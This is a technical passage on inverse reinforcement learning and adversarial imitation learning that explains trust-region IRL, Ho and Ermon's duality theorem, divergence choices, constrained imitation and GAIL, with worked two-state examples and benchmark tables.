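Adversarial methods avoid this computation by improving the policy only a little before changing the cost again, which can make training unstable. *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Diwan, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) also improves the policy only a little, but then corrects the cost so that the new policy is optimal for it.

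Their method replaces exact matching with a penalty, $\beta$ times the relative entropy between the learner's occupancies and the expert's. Instead of following the gradient, it moves the cost a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way towards a target:

$$\tilde c=c_i+\varepsilon\Big(\beta\log\frac{\rho_i}{\rho_E}-c_i\Big),$$

where $c_i$ is the current cost and $\rho_i$ the current occupancies. The target is high for pairs that the learner visits more often than the expert. Diwan and colleagues prove that this direction never points against the dual gradient, since their inner product is a sum of two relative entropies. A short enough step therefore improves the dual, although the proof doesn't give a safe length.

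The proof requires the current policy $\pi_i$ to be soft-optimal for $c_i$. Ordinary dual ascent ensures this by solving the planning problem for $\tilde c$ in full. The new method searches only within a trust region, a limit on how far the policy may move from $\pi_i$ in relative entropy. If this limit has multiplier $\eta$, the new policy minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde c]-H(\pi)+\eta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_i}\Big]=(1+\eta)\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\frac{\tilde c-\eta\log\pi_i}{1+\eta}\Big]-H(\pi)\right).$$

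So the locally optimal policy for $\tilde c$ is globally soft-optimal for the cost inside the brackets. Because $\pi_i$ is itself a softmax policy, $-\log\pi_i$ equals $c_i$ plus the flat term $\gamma PV_i-V_i$, which has no effect on the optimal policy. Dropping that term leaves

$$c_{i+1}=c_i+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\eta}\Big(\beta\log\frac{\rho_i}{\rho_E}-c_i\Big).$$

This is the same update, except that the correction shortens the cost's step to match the policy, which has moved only part of the way.

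In the two-state world, suppose we start from zero cost and the uniform policy, and propose a cost of $2\log 3$ in A. With $\eta=1$, the trust region limits the policy's probability of moving to B to 0.63, short of the expert's 0.75. This is exactly the probability a softmax agent would choose if the cost in A were $\log 3$. The correction therefore halves the proposed cost to $\log 3$, so the next round starts with a cost and policy that match.

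*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) instead restricts each reward update to a region where the likelihood of the demonstrations must rise. Its guarantee still assumes that the policy is exactly optimal after every update.

### From the theorem to robots

With continuous states, the algorithm cannot compute the occupancies exactly, so each round runs the current policy and trains a classifier to distinguish its state-action pairs from the expert's. The classifier's logit estimates $\log(\rho_E/\rho_i)$. The algorithm then proposes a cost, updates the policy within the trust region, obtains $\eta$ and corrects the cost.

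Each cost builds on the previous one, so the current cost depends on all the classifiers trained so far. Diwan and colleagues keep roughly the last hundred classifiers and fit a single network to the older part of the cost. They also enforce the trust region separately in every state and use the largest multiplier in each batch, while the theorem assumes a limit on the average policy change, with a single multiplier. A simpler variant, which follows the theorem more closely, adds a fixed penalty for moving away from the old policy.

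They tested the method on five standard simulated walking and running tasks, a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot, and a Unitree G1 humanoid that had to walk and run. For most tasks, a policy trained by reinforcement learning served as the expert and supplied 30 demonstrations. The humanoid tasks used motion-capture recordings without actions, about 35 for walking and 9 for running. They tuned each method separately for each task and averaged every result over 20 random seeds. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1. They aggregated scores using the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half.

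| Method | Aggregate score |
|---|---|
| Trust-region IRL | 0.79 |
| Trust-region IRL, fixed penalty | 0.63 |
| GAIL (Ho and Ermon's adversarial method) | 0.33 |
| LSIQ (learns a Q-function) | 0.18 |
| AIRL (adversarial, designed to recover rewards) | 0.17 |
| AMP (adversarial, used for motion capture) | 0.12 |
| NEAR (learns a fixed reward from the demonstrations) | 0.10 |

The paper's headline gain of 2.4 times is the ratio of 0.79 to GAIL's 0.33. The fixed-penalty variant did worse, especially on the humanoid, so the best results come from the version that departs further from the theory. The correction seems to matter, because GAIL with the same trust-region technique performed poorly, and so did a version that kept the stored classifiers but did not correct the cost.

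The aggregate omits the successor feature matching method of Jain and colleagues, which is the strongest competitor on some tasks. Diwan and colleagues compared it with trust-region IRL only on the five standard tasks. Successor feature matching was slightly ahead on Half Cheetah, at 1.07 against 1.05, and behind on the other four. The simple averages over the five tasks are 0.90 for trust-region IRL and 0.64 for successor feature matching, a ratio of 1.4.

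Trust-region IRL also takes longer per step than GAIL. On the Ant task, it took 82 seconds per million steps with a store of 100 classifiers, while GAIL took 51.

### Retraining from the learned reward

If the method works as the theorem describes, the final reward should be enough to train a policy from scratch. Diwan and colleagues froze the learned rewards and trained new policies on them, first in the original environment and then in altered ones. They flipped a maze, shortened and disabled the front legs of the Ant, and made the Half Cheetah run into a wind or under Martian gravity. For this test they used a variant of their method whose reward is linear in learned features. Each cell gives the scores of trust-region IRL, AIRL and NEAR, in that order.

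| Task | Original training | Retraining | Altered environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Maze | 1.03 / 0.45 / 0.28 | 0.98 / 0.35 / 0.28 | 0.96 / 0.06 / 0.29 |
| Ant | 0.91 / 0.59 / 0.46 | 0.63 / 0.10 / 0.46 | 0.89 / 0.42 / 0.33 |
| Half Cheetah, wind | 0.83 / 0.39 / 0.09 | 0.70 / 0.08 / 0.09 | 0.63 / 0.16 / 0.10 |
| Half Cheetah, Mars | as above | as above | 0.30 / −0.10 / −0.06 |
| Hopper | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.22 | 0.36 / 0.12 / 0.22 | not tested |

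Trust-region IRL had the highest score in every retraining and transfer test. AIRL lost most of its performance on retraining and learned something useful with only some seeds. Diwan and colleagues attribute this to rewards that are informative only near the policy being trained at the time.

The exception is the original training on Hopper, where AIRL scored 0.68 and trust-region IRL 0.49, so the paper's claim that its method has the best training performance throughout is wrong for this table. The main version of trust-region IRL scored 0.81 on Hopper, so the restriction to a feature-based reward may explain the lower score.

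The rewards also fall short of the theorem. A policy that is globally optimal for its reward should lose nothing when retrained, apart from training noise, but the Ant's score fell from 0.91 to 0.63. The Ant with disabled legs scored 0.89 with a reward learned from an able-bodied expert. It also earned the higher raw return, about 3,900 against 3,400, so the gap isn't explained by the two environments' scores being scaled to different experts. With spreads of around 0.1 across seeds, retraining itself looks unreliable on this task. On the Half Cheetah, the reward transferred fairly well to wind and much less well to Martian gravity.

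## How the penalty on the cost decides what counts as a match

For the deterministic expert, dual ascent drove the cost to infinity, and tolerating a small mismatch kept it finite. Ho and Ermon turned this link between mismatch and cost into a general theorem. They subtract a convex penalty $\psi(c)$, the cost regulariser, from the dual objective. Writing $\rho\cdot c$ for the sum of $\rho(s,a)\,c(s,a)$ over all pairs, IRL then solves

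$$\max_c\ \Big\{\min_\rho\big[\rho\cdot c-H(\rho)\big]-\rho_E\cdot c-\psi(c)\Big\}.$$

Call the resulting cost $\tilde c$. A planner with the entropy bonus then finds the best policy for $\tilde c$. According to the theorem, the occupancies of that policy minimise

$$\psi^*(\rho-\rho_E)-H(\rho),$$

where $\psi^*$ is the convex conjugate of the penalty. Running IRL and then planning is therefore a form of imitation, and the penalty on costs determines how the learner measures its distance from the expert.

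### The proof

Everything happens in one function,

$$L(\rho,c)=(\rho-\rho_E)\cdot c-\psi(c)-H(\rho).$$

1. Fix $\rho$ and let the cost vary. By the definition of the conjugate, the largest value of $L$ is $\psi^*(\rho-\rho_E)-H(\rho)$. Let $\rho^*$ be the occupancies that make this as small as possible.
2. $L$ is convex in $\rho$ and concave in $c$, and the achievable occupancies form a closed, bounded, convex set. A minimax theorem therefore gives the same value whichever player commits first.
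3. The cost $\tilde c$ is the best choice for a player who commits to a cost first, and $\rho^*$ is the best choice for a player who commits to occupancies first. Since both orders have the same value, $(\rho^*,\tilde c)$ is a saddle point, so $\rho^*$ minimises $L(\cdot,\tilde c)$.
4. The planner minimises $\rho\cdot\tilde c-H(\rho)$, which differs from $L(\rho,\tilde c)$ only by a constant. Because $-H$ is strictly convex, there is only one minimiser, so the planner returns $\rho^*$.

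The proof assumes that a best cost exists, but none does if there is no penalty and the expert is deterministic. A penalty that grows like the square of the cost guarantees that one exists.

Only the last step uses strict convexity. If the entropy weight is zero, $\rho^*$ is still optimal for $\tilde c$, but it may not be the only optimum. In the two-state world with no penalty and no entropy, $\tilde c$ is flat, so the planner may return any policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) proved in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that any strictly convex function of the action probabilities in each state gives a strictly convex function of the occupancies. The learner could therefore use sparse Tsallis entropy instead, for example, which allows an optimal policy to give some actions zero probability.

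A strongly convex penalty makes both the policy and the cost unique, as Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) note in *IQ-Learn*. The cost is unique only because of the penalty, since the demonstrations are still equally consistent with any two costs that differ by a flat cost.

### The entropy bonus can spoil the match

When the learner matches the expert exactly, $(\rho-\rho_E)\cdot c$ is zero for every cost $c$, so the cost player would switch to any cost with a lower penalty. An exact match is therefore possible only if the expert is soft-optimal for a cost that minimizes the penalty.

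If $\psi$ is constant, it penalizes all costs equally, and the learner copies the expert whenever a best cost exists. If $\psi$ is zero on a class of costs and infinite elsewhere, the learner can use any cost in the class but none outside it. The running example's expert is soft-optimal for costs of 0.66, −0.22, −0.66 and 0.22, which all lie between −1 and 1, so a learner limited to costs in that range still copies it exactly.

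The penalty $\tfrac12\|c\|^2$ is smallest at zero cost, where the soft-optimal policy is uniform. The learned policy therefore falls between the uniform policy and the expert's. In the two-state world, it switches out of A with probability 0.57 and stays in B with probability 0.55. The expert does each with probability 0.75, so the learned policy is much closer to uniform. The mismatch term is too small relative to the entropy to bring it closer to the expert's. Making the penalty a hundred times weaker brings every occupancy within 0.01 of the expert's.

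Reducing the entropy weight also shrinks this bias, and Ho and Ermon set the weight to zero in all but one of their tasks. The learner can then match the expert exactly under their penalty. But the final cost is constant on the pairs the expert visits, so planning from that cost alone would not recover the expert's policy.

### From penalties to mismatches

The table lists the main choices and the value of each mismatch for the uniform policy, whose occupancies differ from the expert's by $(7,-3,-5,1)/32$. The values are on different scales, so they can't be compared between rows.

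| Penalty on the cost | Mismatch $\psi^*(\rho-\rho_E)$ | Uniform policy |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Zero for an exact match, otherwise infinite | ∞ |
| Cost is $\sum_i w_if_i$ with $\lVert w\rVert_2\le1$ | Euclidean distance between feature expectations | 0.177 |
| Cost is a weighted average of the $f_i$ | Largest excess on any one feature | 0.125 |
| Cost lies between −1 and 1 | L1 distance, twice the total variation | 0.5 |
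| $\tfrac12\lVert c\rVert^2$ | Half the squared Euclidean distance | 0.041 |
| Cost is 1-Lipschitz | Wasserstein distance | 0.375 |
| Adversarial penalty | Jensen-Shannon divergence, minus $2\log2$ | 0.085 before subtracting |
| Expert's average of $c^2/4$ | Chi-squared divergence | 0.42 |
| Expert's average of $f^*(c)-c$ | $f$-divergence | Depends on $f$ |

The features in the second and third rows are the state indicators. These two penalties recover Abbeel and Ng's older feature matching method and the worst-case game behind MWAL and LPAL, each with an entropy bonus added. Ho and Ermon point out that enlarging the cost class by a constant factor has the same effect as lowering the entropy weight, so the penalties recover the original methods as the factor goes to infinity.

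With costs between −1 and 1, the cost player sets the cost to 1 wherever the learner visits too often and to −1 wherever it visits too rarely. The score is then the sum of the absolute discrepancies, which is 16/32. With the squared-norm penalty, maximising $x\cdot c-\tfrac12\|c\|^2$ gives $c=x$, so the cost equals the mismatch, and the uniform policy's score is half of 84/1024.

If a cost is 1-Lipschitz, its values at two state-action pairs can't differ by more than the distance between the pairs, under a metric the designer chooses. By a classical duality result, the largest excess cost in this class equals the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to move the learner's occupancies onto the expert's, where work is the amount moved times how far it goes. Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues (2019) used this distance in *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* to treat imitation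 by optimal transport as a case of Ho and Ermon's theorem, with the learned potential serving as the reward.

The value in the table assumes that pairs in the same state are 1 apart and pairs in different states are 2 apart. In units of 1/32, the plan that takes the least work moves 3 from staying in A to switching out of A, 4 from staying in A to staying in B, and 1 from switching out of B to staying there. The total work is $3+8+1=12$. If all pairs were 1 apart, the work would be 8, which is the total variation distance.

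Ho and Ermon's own penalty allows any negative cost and charges

$$\psi_{GA}(c)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\big[-c(s,a)-\log(1-e^{c(s,a)})\big].$$

The formula looks arbitrary until it goes into the conjugate. The terms $-\rho_E\cdot c$ cancel, and substituting $c=\log D$ leaves

$$\max_D\ \sum_{s,a}\big[\rho(s,a)\log D(s,a)+\rho_E(s,a)\log(1-D(s,a))\big],$$

with $D$ between 0 and 1. This is the score of a classifier, or discriminator, that estimates the probability that a pair came from the learner. The best one is $D=\rho/(\rho+\rho_E)$. Its score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which adds the relative entropies of the two distributions from their average, minus $2\log 2$. GAIL trains a neural network to play this classifier's part.

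### One recipe for every f-divergence

An $f$-divergence compares two distributions through their ratio. For a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, it is

$$D_f(\rho\,\|\,\rho_E)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\,f\!\left(\frac{\rho(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)}\right).$$

Ho and Ermon showed how to build a penalty for any such divergence that comes from a classifier's loss function. Their construction treats the two distributions alike, so it gives only symmetric divergences. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) removed that restriction with the penalty in the last row of the table. After the same cancellation as before, we maximise $\rho\cdot c-\rho_E\cdot f^*(c)$ separately for each pair. With $u=\rho/\rho_E$, each pair contributes $\rho_E$ times the largest value of $uc-f^*(c)$, which is $f(u)$. Summing $\rho_E f(u)$ over all pairs gives $D_f$.

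The best cost is $c=f'(u)$. Since $f$ is convex, this cost never falls as the learner visits a pair more often relative to the expert. Conversely, any cost that rises with $u$ is the derivative of some convex $f$, so it corresponds to an $f$-divergence.

Chi-squared is the case $f(u)=(u-1)^2$, for which $f^*(c)-c=c^2/4$. The penalty resembles the squared norm, but it weights each pair by how often the expert visits it. It therefore penalizes costs only lightly on pairs the expert rarely visits, so the divergence can be very large. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) keeps both the divergence and the costs bounded by averaging the squared cost over the expert's and the learner's pairs together.

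### Pairs the expert never visits

The relative entropy, or KL divergence, between learner and expert comes in two directions:

$$\text{forward: }\sum_{s,a}\rho_E\log\frac{\rho_E}{\rho},\qquad \text{reverse: }\sum_{s,a}\rho\log\frac{\rho}{\rho_E}.$$

If the learner visits a state-action pair that the expert never visits, reverse KL is infinite. The pair adds nothing directly to forward KL, but the learner has less time left for the pairs the expert does visit. If the expert visits a pair that the learner never visits, forward KL is infinite and the pair adds nothing directly to reverse KL. Suppose the expert in the two-state world switches once and then stays in B. The uniform policy has a forward KL of 0.84 from this expert and an infinite reverse KL. The Jensen-Shannon divergence can't exceed $2\log2$, about 1.39, in either situation.

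The direction of the KL divergence matters most when the learner can't match the expert. Suppose expert drivers pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the learner's steering must follow a single bell curve. Forward KL favours a wide curve centred on the obstacle and covering both routes, while reverse KL favours one side. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, argue that imitating any one of the expert's modes is enough in many tasks, and that behavioural cloning and GAIL often interpolate between modes. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) also adopts reverse KL to avoid unsafe interpolation. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) prefers reverse KL for a different reason, which is that it compares actions in the states the learner reaches, where cloning goes wrong.

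Ghasemipour and colleagues tried to test whether the direction matters. Reverse KL gives the cost $\log(\rho/\rho_E)$, up to a constant, which AIRL uses. Forward KL gives $-\rho_E/\rho$. They rejected this cost because its average over the learner's own occupancies is always −1, and concluded that it provides no training signal. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the cost still differs between pairs and a planner responds to those differences. For the uniform policy and the running example's expert, the costs are −0.42, −1.25, −2.25 and −0.75, which correctly favour staying in B.

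Their replacement, FAIRL, uses the reward $(\rho_E/\rho)\log(\rho/\rho_E)$. Its average is minus the forward KL, as intended, but the policy update holds the reward fixed and favors the pairs where it is higher. In the same example, the rewards are 0.36, −0.28, −1.82 and 0.22, so a planner would stay in A and move away from the expert. The reward increases with $\rho_E/\rho$ only while the learner visits a pair more than 2.7 times as often as the expert. It can therefore bring a learner that starts far away closer to the expert, but it pushes the learner away once the two are close.

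This makes the experiment hard to interpret. With four demonstrations, the methods achieved the following average returns on simulated walking and running tasks when each policy took its most likely actions.

| Task | Behavioural cloning | AIRL | FAIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −62 | 8,043 | 7,924 |
| Ant | 82 | 6,024 | 6,607 |
| Walker | 1,804 | 3,979 | 4,297 |
| Hopper | 1,435 | 3,393 | 3,379 |

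Ghasemipour and colleagues concluded that the advantage over cloning comes from matching the states the expert visits, whichever KL direction the learner uses. The gap is far too large for tuning to explain. They left open whether reverse KL is better when the expert has several modes, since their tasks did not test that. Because FAIRL doesn't follow the gradient of forward KL, its scores are weak evidence about that divergence.

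### Small classes and rich ones

A constant penalty gives the strictest possible match, which is a mistake when demonstrations are few. Suppose the only demonstration in the two-state world is a run that switches to B, stays one step, switches back, switches to B again and remains there. Its occupancies are $(0,9,5,2)/16$. A learner that matches all four will never stay in A, although the expert stays there with probability 1/4. A maximum-entropy learner that matches only the share of time in A stays there with probability 1/8, which is also too low, but it does not rule out staying just because the demonstration never shows it.

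In a large environment, the demonstrations leave out nearly every state-action pair. Ho and Ermon note that exact matching would stop the learned policy from visiting the missing pairs. A small cost class avoids this by generalising across pairs that share features, as with the road costs in the taxi study.

However, the class of allowed costs may not contain the one the expert is minimizing, which is why the learner with only state indicators failed to copy the expert who always switches. Ho and Ermon describe apprenticeship learning as forcing the expert's policy to be encoded as one of the allowed costs.

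The adversarial penalty was meant to combine the benefits of both. It allows any negative cost, and it adapts to the demonstrations because it is an average over the expert's data. But it doesn't by itself solve the problem of unseen state-action pairs. When states are continuous, the learner's samples almost never coincide with the expert's. An unrestricted classifier could therefore tell them apart perfectly, and the divergence would stay at its maximum however good the policy was.

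The method still works because a neural network can't represent every classifier, and designers restrict it further. For example, Ghasemipour and colleagues penalised steep gradients in the discriminator, which brings its costs closer to the Lipschitz class. The effective cost class therefore depends on the network and its training as well as on the formula for $\psi$.

### Recent work on choosing the divergence

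*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), argues for Wasserstein distances when the learner's and expert's occupancies barely overlap, as often happens early in training. Suppose the expert stays at one end of a corridor. Total variation is the same whether the learner stays one cell away or nine, so it offers no reward for getting closer. The Wasserstein distance falls from 9 to 1 when the learner stays one cell away instead of nine, so it does reward getting closer.

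The advantage depends on the ground cost, the designer's measure of distance between pairs. Zhu and colleagues treat it as a modelling choice, and the two answers for the uniform policy, 12/32 and 8/32, show why. Under straight-line distance, two positions on either side of a wall count as close, even if the route between them is long. A Lipschitz class also excludes sudden changes in cost, such as those at the edge of a cliff, unless the designer's distance is large there.

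Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, searched for a reward directly. They had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, combine and modify reward functions of the logit $\ell=\log(\rho_E/\rho)$, trained a policy with each of 200 candidates on a small Space Invaders game, and kept those that ended closest to the expert in Wasserstein distance. The winner was

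$$r(\ell)=\tfrac12\,\text{sigmoid}(\ell)\,[\tanh(\ell)+1].$$

On the game used for the search, the new reward reduced the distance to the expert by 20% compared with GAIL and raised the normalised return by 12.5%. It also outperformed the existing rewards on two other small games. On five simulated robot tasks it had the best mean score, although AIRL's median was slightly higher. When Chirra and colleagues varied how they regularised the discriminator, the new reward outperformed GAIL in only three of five settings.

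Chirra and colleagues attribute the improvement to a reward that stays between 0 and 1 and is almost zero where the learner visits a pair more than about six times as often as the expert. GAIL still gives such pairs a noticeable reward, and many of them come from near-random behaviour. FAIRL did badly in these tests, which Chirra and colleagues attribute to its unbounded penalties. Its reward also changes in the wrong direction near the expert, which may have contributed. The shared settings may have contributed too, since Ghasemipour and colleagues had needed a separate tuning range for FAIRL.

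The paper lists as a limitation that the discovered reward corresponds to no valid $f$-divergence and so has no theoretical guarantee. By the recipe above, it does correspond to one. In terms of $u=\rho/\rho_E$, the reward simplifies to

$$r=\frac{1}{(1+u)(1+u^2)},$$

which falls steadily as $u$ grows. The cost $-r$ therefore rises with $u$ and is the derivative of a convex function. Ho and Ermon's theorem covers it like any other, though the theorem can't explain why it trains better than its rivals. It is equally silent about adding a constant to the reward, which has no effect when occupancies sum to one. In games that can end early, a constant matters a great deal: AIRL did poorly there, probably because its mostly negative rewards encouraged the agent to finish quickly.

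The divergence can also be chosen for robustness. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) needs a divergence that stays small when the environment's transition probabilities change slightly. Total variation has this property, but its $f$ has a kink at $u=1$, and the method requires a smooth function. The paper therefore uses $f(u)=\tfrac12\log\cosh(u-1)$, which never exceeds the total variation function, so any upper bound on total variation also holds for this divergence. Reverse KL would not qualify, because $u\log u$ eventually outgrows any multiple of $|u-1|$.

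### Experts who obey a limit

An expert's behaviour may reflect a limit as well as a preference. A delivery driver chooses routes partly by taste and partly by how much fuel is in the tank. Shao, Varakantham and Cheng (2024), in *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that can measure consumption $d(s,a)$ but doesn't know the limit. It has only the expert's own consumption to go by, so they solve

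$$\min_\rho\ \psi^*(\rho-\rho_E)-H(\rho)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho\cdot d\le\rho_E\cdot d.$$

The constraint brings in a second multiplier, $\lambda\ge0$, and the function in the proof becomes

$$(\rho-\rho_E)\cdot(c+\lambda d)-\psi(c)-H(\rho).$$

The planner now minimises the combined cost $c+\lambda d$. The theorem still applies if we replace $c$ with this combined cost and use a new penalty that does not grow when the combined cost increases in the direction of $d$.

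If the learner matches the expert exactly, it uses exactly as much fuel, and the constraint adds nothing. It becomes useful when the match is approximate. The learner with the squared penalty spent 72% of its discounted time in A, against the expert's 62.5%. Let $d$ be 1 in A and 0 in B. The multiplier then rises to $2\log3$, the learned cost drops to zero, and the policy becomes exactly the expert's. (The match is perfect only because this expert happens to be the most random policy with its share of time in A.)

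In practice, Shao and colleagues update a discriminator, the policy and $\lambda$ in turn, raising $\lambda$ while the learner consumes more than the expert. A second version tunes $\lambda$ by cross-validation during training. In simulated robot tasks, standard imitation methods reproduced limited experts poorly, and the version with cross-validation did best. But the method can be stricter than the real limit. For example, if an expert driver always comes home with half a tank, the method penalizes the learner for using more than half, even though a full tank is available.

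The example also shows that a limit and a preference can produce the same behaviour. The maximum-entropy learner fitted this expert with a cost of $2\log3$ in A, and the constrained learner fits it with a limit whose Lagrange multiplier has the same value. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that, in general, given a strictly convex regulariser and Slater's condition, an agent with limits behaves exactly like an agent without them whose reward includes the constraints weighted by their Lagrange multipliers.

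Without strict convexity, the equivalence no longer holds. Suppose an agent with no entropy bonus incurs a cost of 1 for each step in B but can be in A for at most 5/8 of its discounted time. It has to divide its time between A and B, and the running example's expert would be one optimal way to do so. The Lagrange multiplier on the limit adds a cost of 1 per step in A, so the combined cost is the same in A and B. A planner given only that combined cost could stay in A forever and violate the limit.

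## Adversarial training of a policy and a classifier

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the algorithm Ho and Ermon built on their adversarial penalty, estimates the occupancies and the best classifier from samples, because neither can be computed exactly in a large environment. It uses one neural network as the policy and another as the discriminator $D$. GAIL is named after generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images by fooling a classifier trained to detect fakes.

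### One round of GAIL

Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator that raises the average of $\log D$ over the learner's pairs plus the average of $\log(1-D)$ over the expert's.
3. Treat $\log D$ as the cost, estimate the total cost that follows each action, and shift the policy towards the cheaper actions.

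The third step uses trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which keeps each policy update within a trust region.

Here $D$ is the probability that a pair came from the learner. The cost $\log D$ is close to zero on pairs typical of the learner and strongly negative on pairs that look like the expert's. Because $D$ is below 1, the cost is always negative and the reward, $-\log D$, is always positive. Several later papers define $D$ as the probability that the pair came from the expert, so they write the same reward as $-\log(1-D)$.

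In the two-state world, suppose the learner starts with the uniform policy and the discriminator is the best possible one, $\rho/(\rho+\rho_E)$.

| State and action | Learner | Expert | $D$ | Cost $\log D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 12/32 | 5/32 | 0.71 | −0.35 |
| A, switch | 12/32 | 15/32 | 0.44 | −0.81 |
| B, stay | 4/32 | 9/32 | 0.31 | −1.18 |
| B, switch | 4/32 | 3/32 | 0.57 | −0.56 |

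In each state, the expert's preferred action has the lower cost. With later costs included, the cost of switching in A is 0.61 lower than that of staying, and the cost of staying in B is 0.76 lower than that of switching. A small policy step therefore raises the probability of the preferred action in each state from 1/2 towards the expert's 3/4.

Solving the planning problem in full would overshoot. The best policy for these costs switches once and then stays in B, so it never uses two of the state-action pairs, staying in A and leaving B. The best discriminator against that policy gives $D=0$ on those two pairs. Their cost then falls to $-\infty$, and the next full solution would return to them. The small policy steps prevent this.

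When the learner matches the expert exactly, $\rho/(\rho+\rho_E)$ is 1/2 everywhere. Every action then has the same cost, $\log\frac12 \approx -0.69$, so changing the policy would not lower its expected cost. The useful output of GAIL is therefore the policy rather than the final cost function.

### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid with 17 controls walk. The experts were policies trained with TRPO on the true cost. Each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. The table gives results for six of the tasks with the fewest demonstrations used, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100. Feature matching here means a neural-network version of Abbeel and Ng's method.

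| Task | Demonstrations | GAIL | Behavioural cloning | Feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 101 | −4 | 21 |
| Hopper | 4 | 101 | 1 | 100 |
| Walker | 4 | 73 | 0 | 54 |
| Ant | 4 | 76 | 39 | −46 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 107 | 13 | 53 |
| Reacher | 4 | −61 | 82 | not reported |

GAIL scored at least 70 on every task with every number of demonstrations, except on Reacher with four. On Humanoid it reached expert level with every dataset, while cloning scored only 59 with 240 demonstrations. Cloning clearly beat GAIL only on Reacher, in which a simple arm moves to a target. With four demonstrations on that task, a small entropy bonus raised GAIL's score from −61 to 28, still far behind cloning. With 11, the two methods were about level.

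GAIL needed few demonstrations but many environment steps. It used 1.5 million on each of the three simplest tasks, 10 million on Reacher, 25 million on most of the others and 75 million on Humanoid. Ho and Ermon described this as comparable to the number TRPO needed to train the experts with the true cost function.

The way the demonstrations were prepared in the 2016 experiments also favoured GAIL over cloning. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues explain in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) that the standard set-up keeps only every 20th step of each expert run to make imitation harder, and that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it gets the full runs. In *C-GAIL* (2024), Luo, Pearce and colleagues report a higher average return for cloning than for GAIL on four of five locomotion tasks. The 2016 results are good evidence that GAIL can work from sparse data, but they exaggerate its general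 advantage over cloning.

### A classifier that is too good

When states are continuous, an unrestricted discriminator can perfectly separate the learner's samples from the expert's. It then assigns $D=1$ to every learner sample, so the cost is $\log 1=0$ whether the learner nearly matches the expert or fails completely, and the policy gets no signal about how to improve. This cannot happen to the uniform learner in the two-state world, because the learner and the expert both visit all four state-action pairs.

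*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) describes this failure and a related one. Even when the discriminator is imperfect, its decision boundary moves every time the policy changes, so the policy is trained on a reward that keeps changing. In one of the paper's runs, an adversarial method learned a stylised walk and then partly lost it as training continued.

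The usual remedy is to restrict the classifier, for instance by penalising steep gradients or slowing its learning. Trust-region IRL doesn't need these restrictions, so Diwan and colleagues can train its classifier as accurately as the data allow.

### Rewards that prolong or shorten episodes

Many tasks end early, for example when a robot falls over or reaches its goal. Standard implementations give no reward after that point, so a reward that is always positive, as in GAIL, encourages the learner to prolong the episode, while one that is always negative, such as $\log(1-D)$, encourages it to end the episode.

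Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. Suppose the learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. Moving from 1 to 2 makes up half of the steps for both, so $D=1/2$ there and the reward is 0.69. The final step to the goal has $D=1/3$ and a reward of 1.10, and the step back has $D=1$ and a reward of zero. With $\gamma=0.99$, the detour earns 2.44 and the expert's direct route earns 1.78. The detour earns more whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.73. Further loops do not lower the reward for moving from 1 to 2, because that move still makes up half of the learner's steps.

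The same bias can make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed $D$ at 1/2 for every pair on Hopper, a one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. The learner saw no demonstrations, yet it reached about a third of the expert's return and beat behavioural cloning, because staying upright earned more reward. On a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible, the positive reward made the learner fail completely, despite 600 human demonstrations.

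AIRL's reward, $\log(1-D)-\log D$, can take either sign but is still biased. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner from the expert, so most rewards are negative and the learner tends to end the episode.

The fix is an absorbing state, which the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. The discriminator scores this state like any other. If the expert finishes quickly, it spends a lot of discounted time there, and a learner no longer gains by prolonging the episode. Every policy's total occupancy is one again, so adding a constant to the reward doesn't change how policies rank. With this correction, the learner quickly mastered the robot-arm task.

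Kostrikov and colleagues also reduced the number of environment steps by a factor of about ten. Their algorithm stores all past transitions and trains both networks on them, whereas GAIL discards its samples after each round. The discriminator therefore compares the expert with a mixture of all the learner's past policies rather than with the current policy. Reweighting the samples would correct this in principle, but the algorithm worked well without it.

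### Updates that go round in circles

Alternating updates need not converge even with exact gradients and episodes of fixed length. Replace the discriminator in the two-state world with a single number $d$, the extra cost of a step in A. If the learner spends a share $x$ of its discounted time in A, its excess cost over the expert is

$$d\,\big(x-\tfrac58\big).$$

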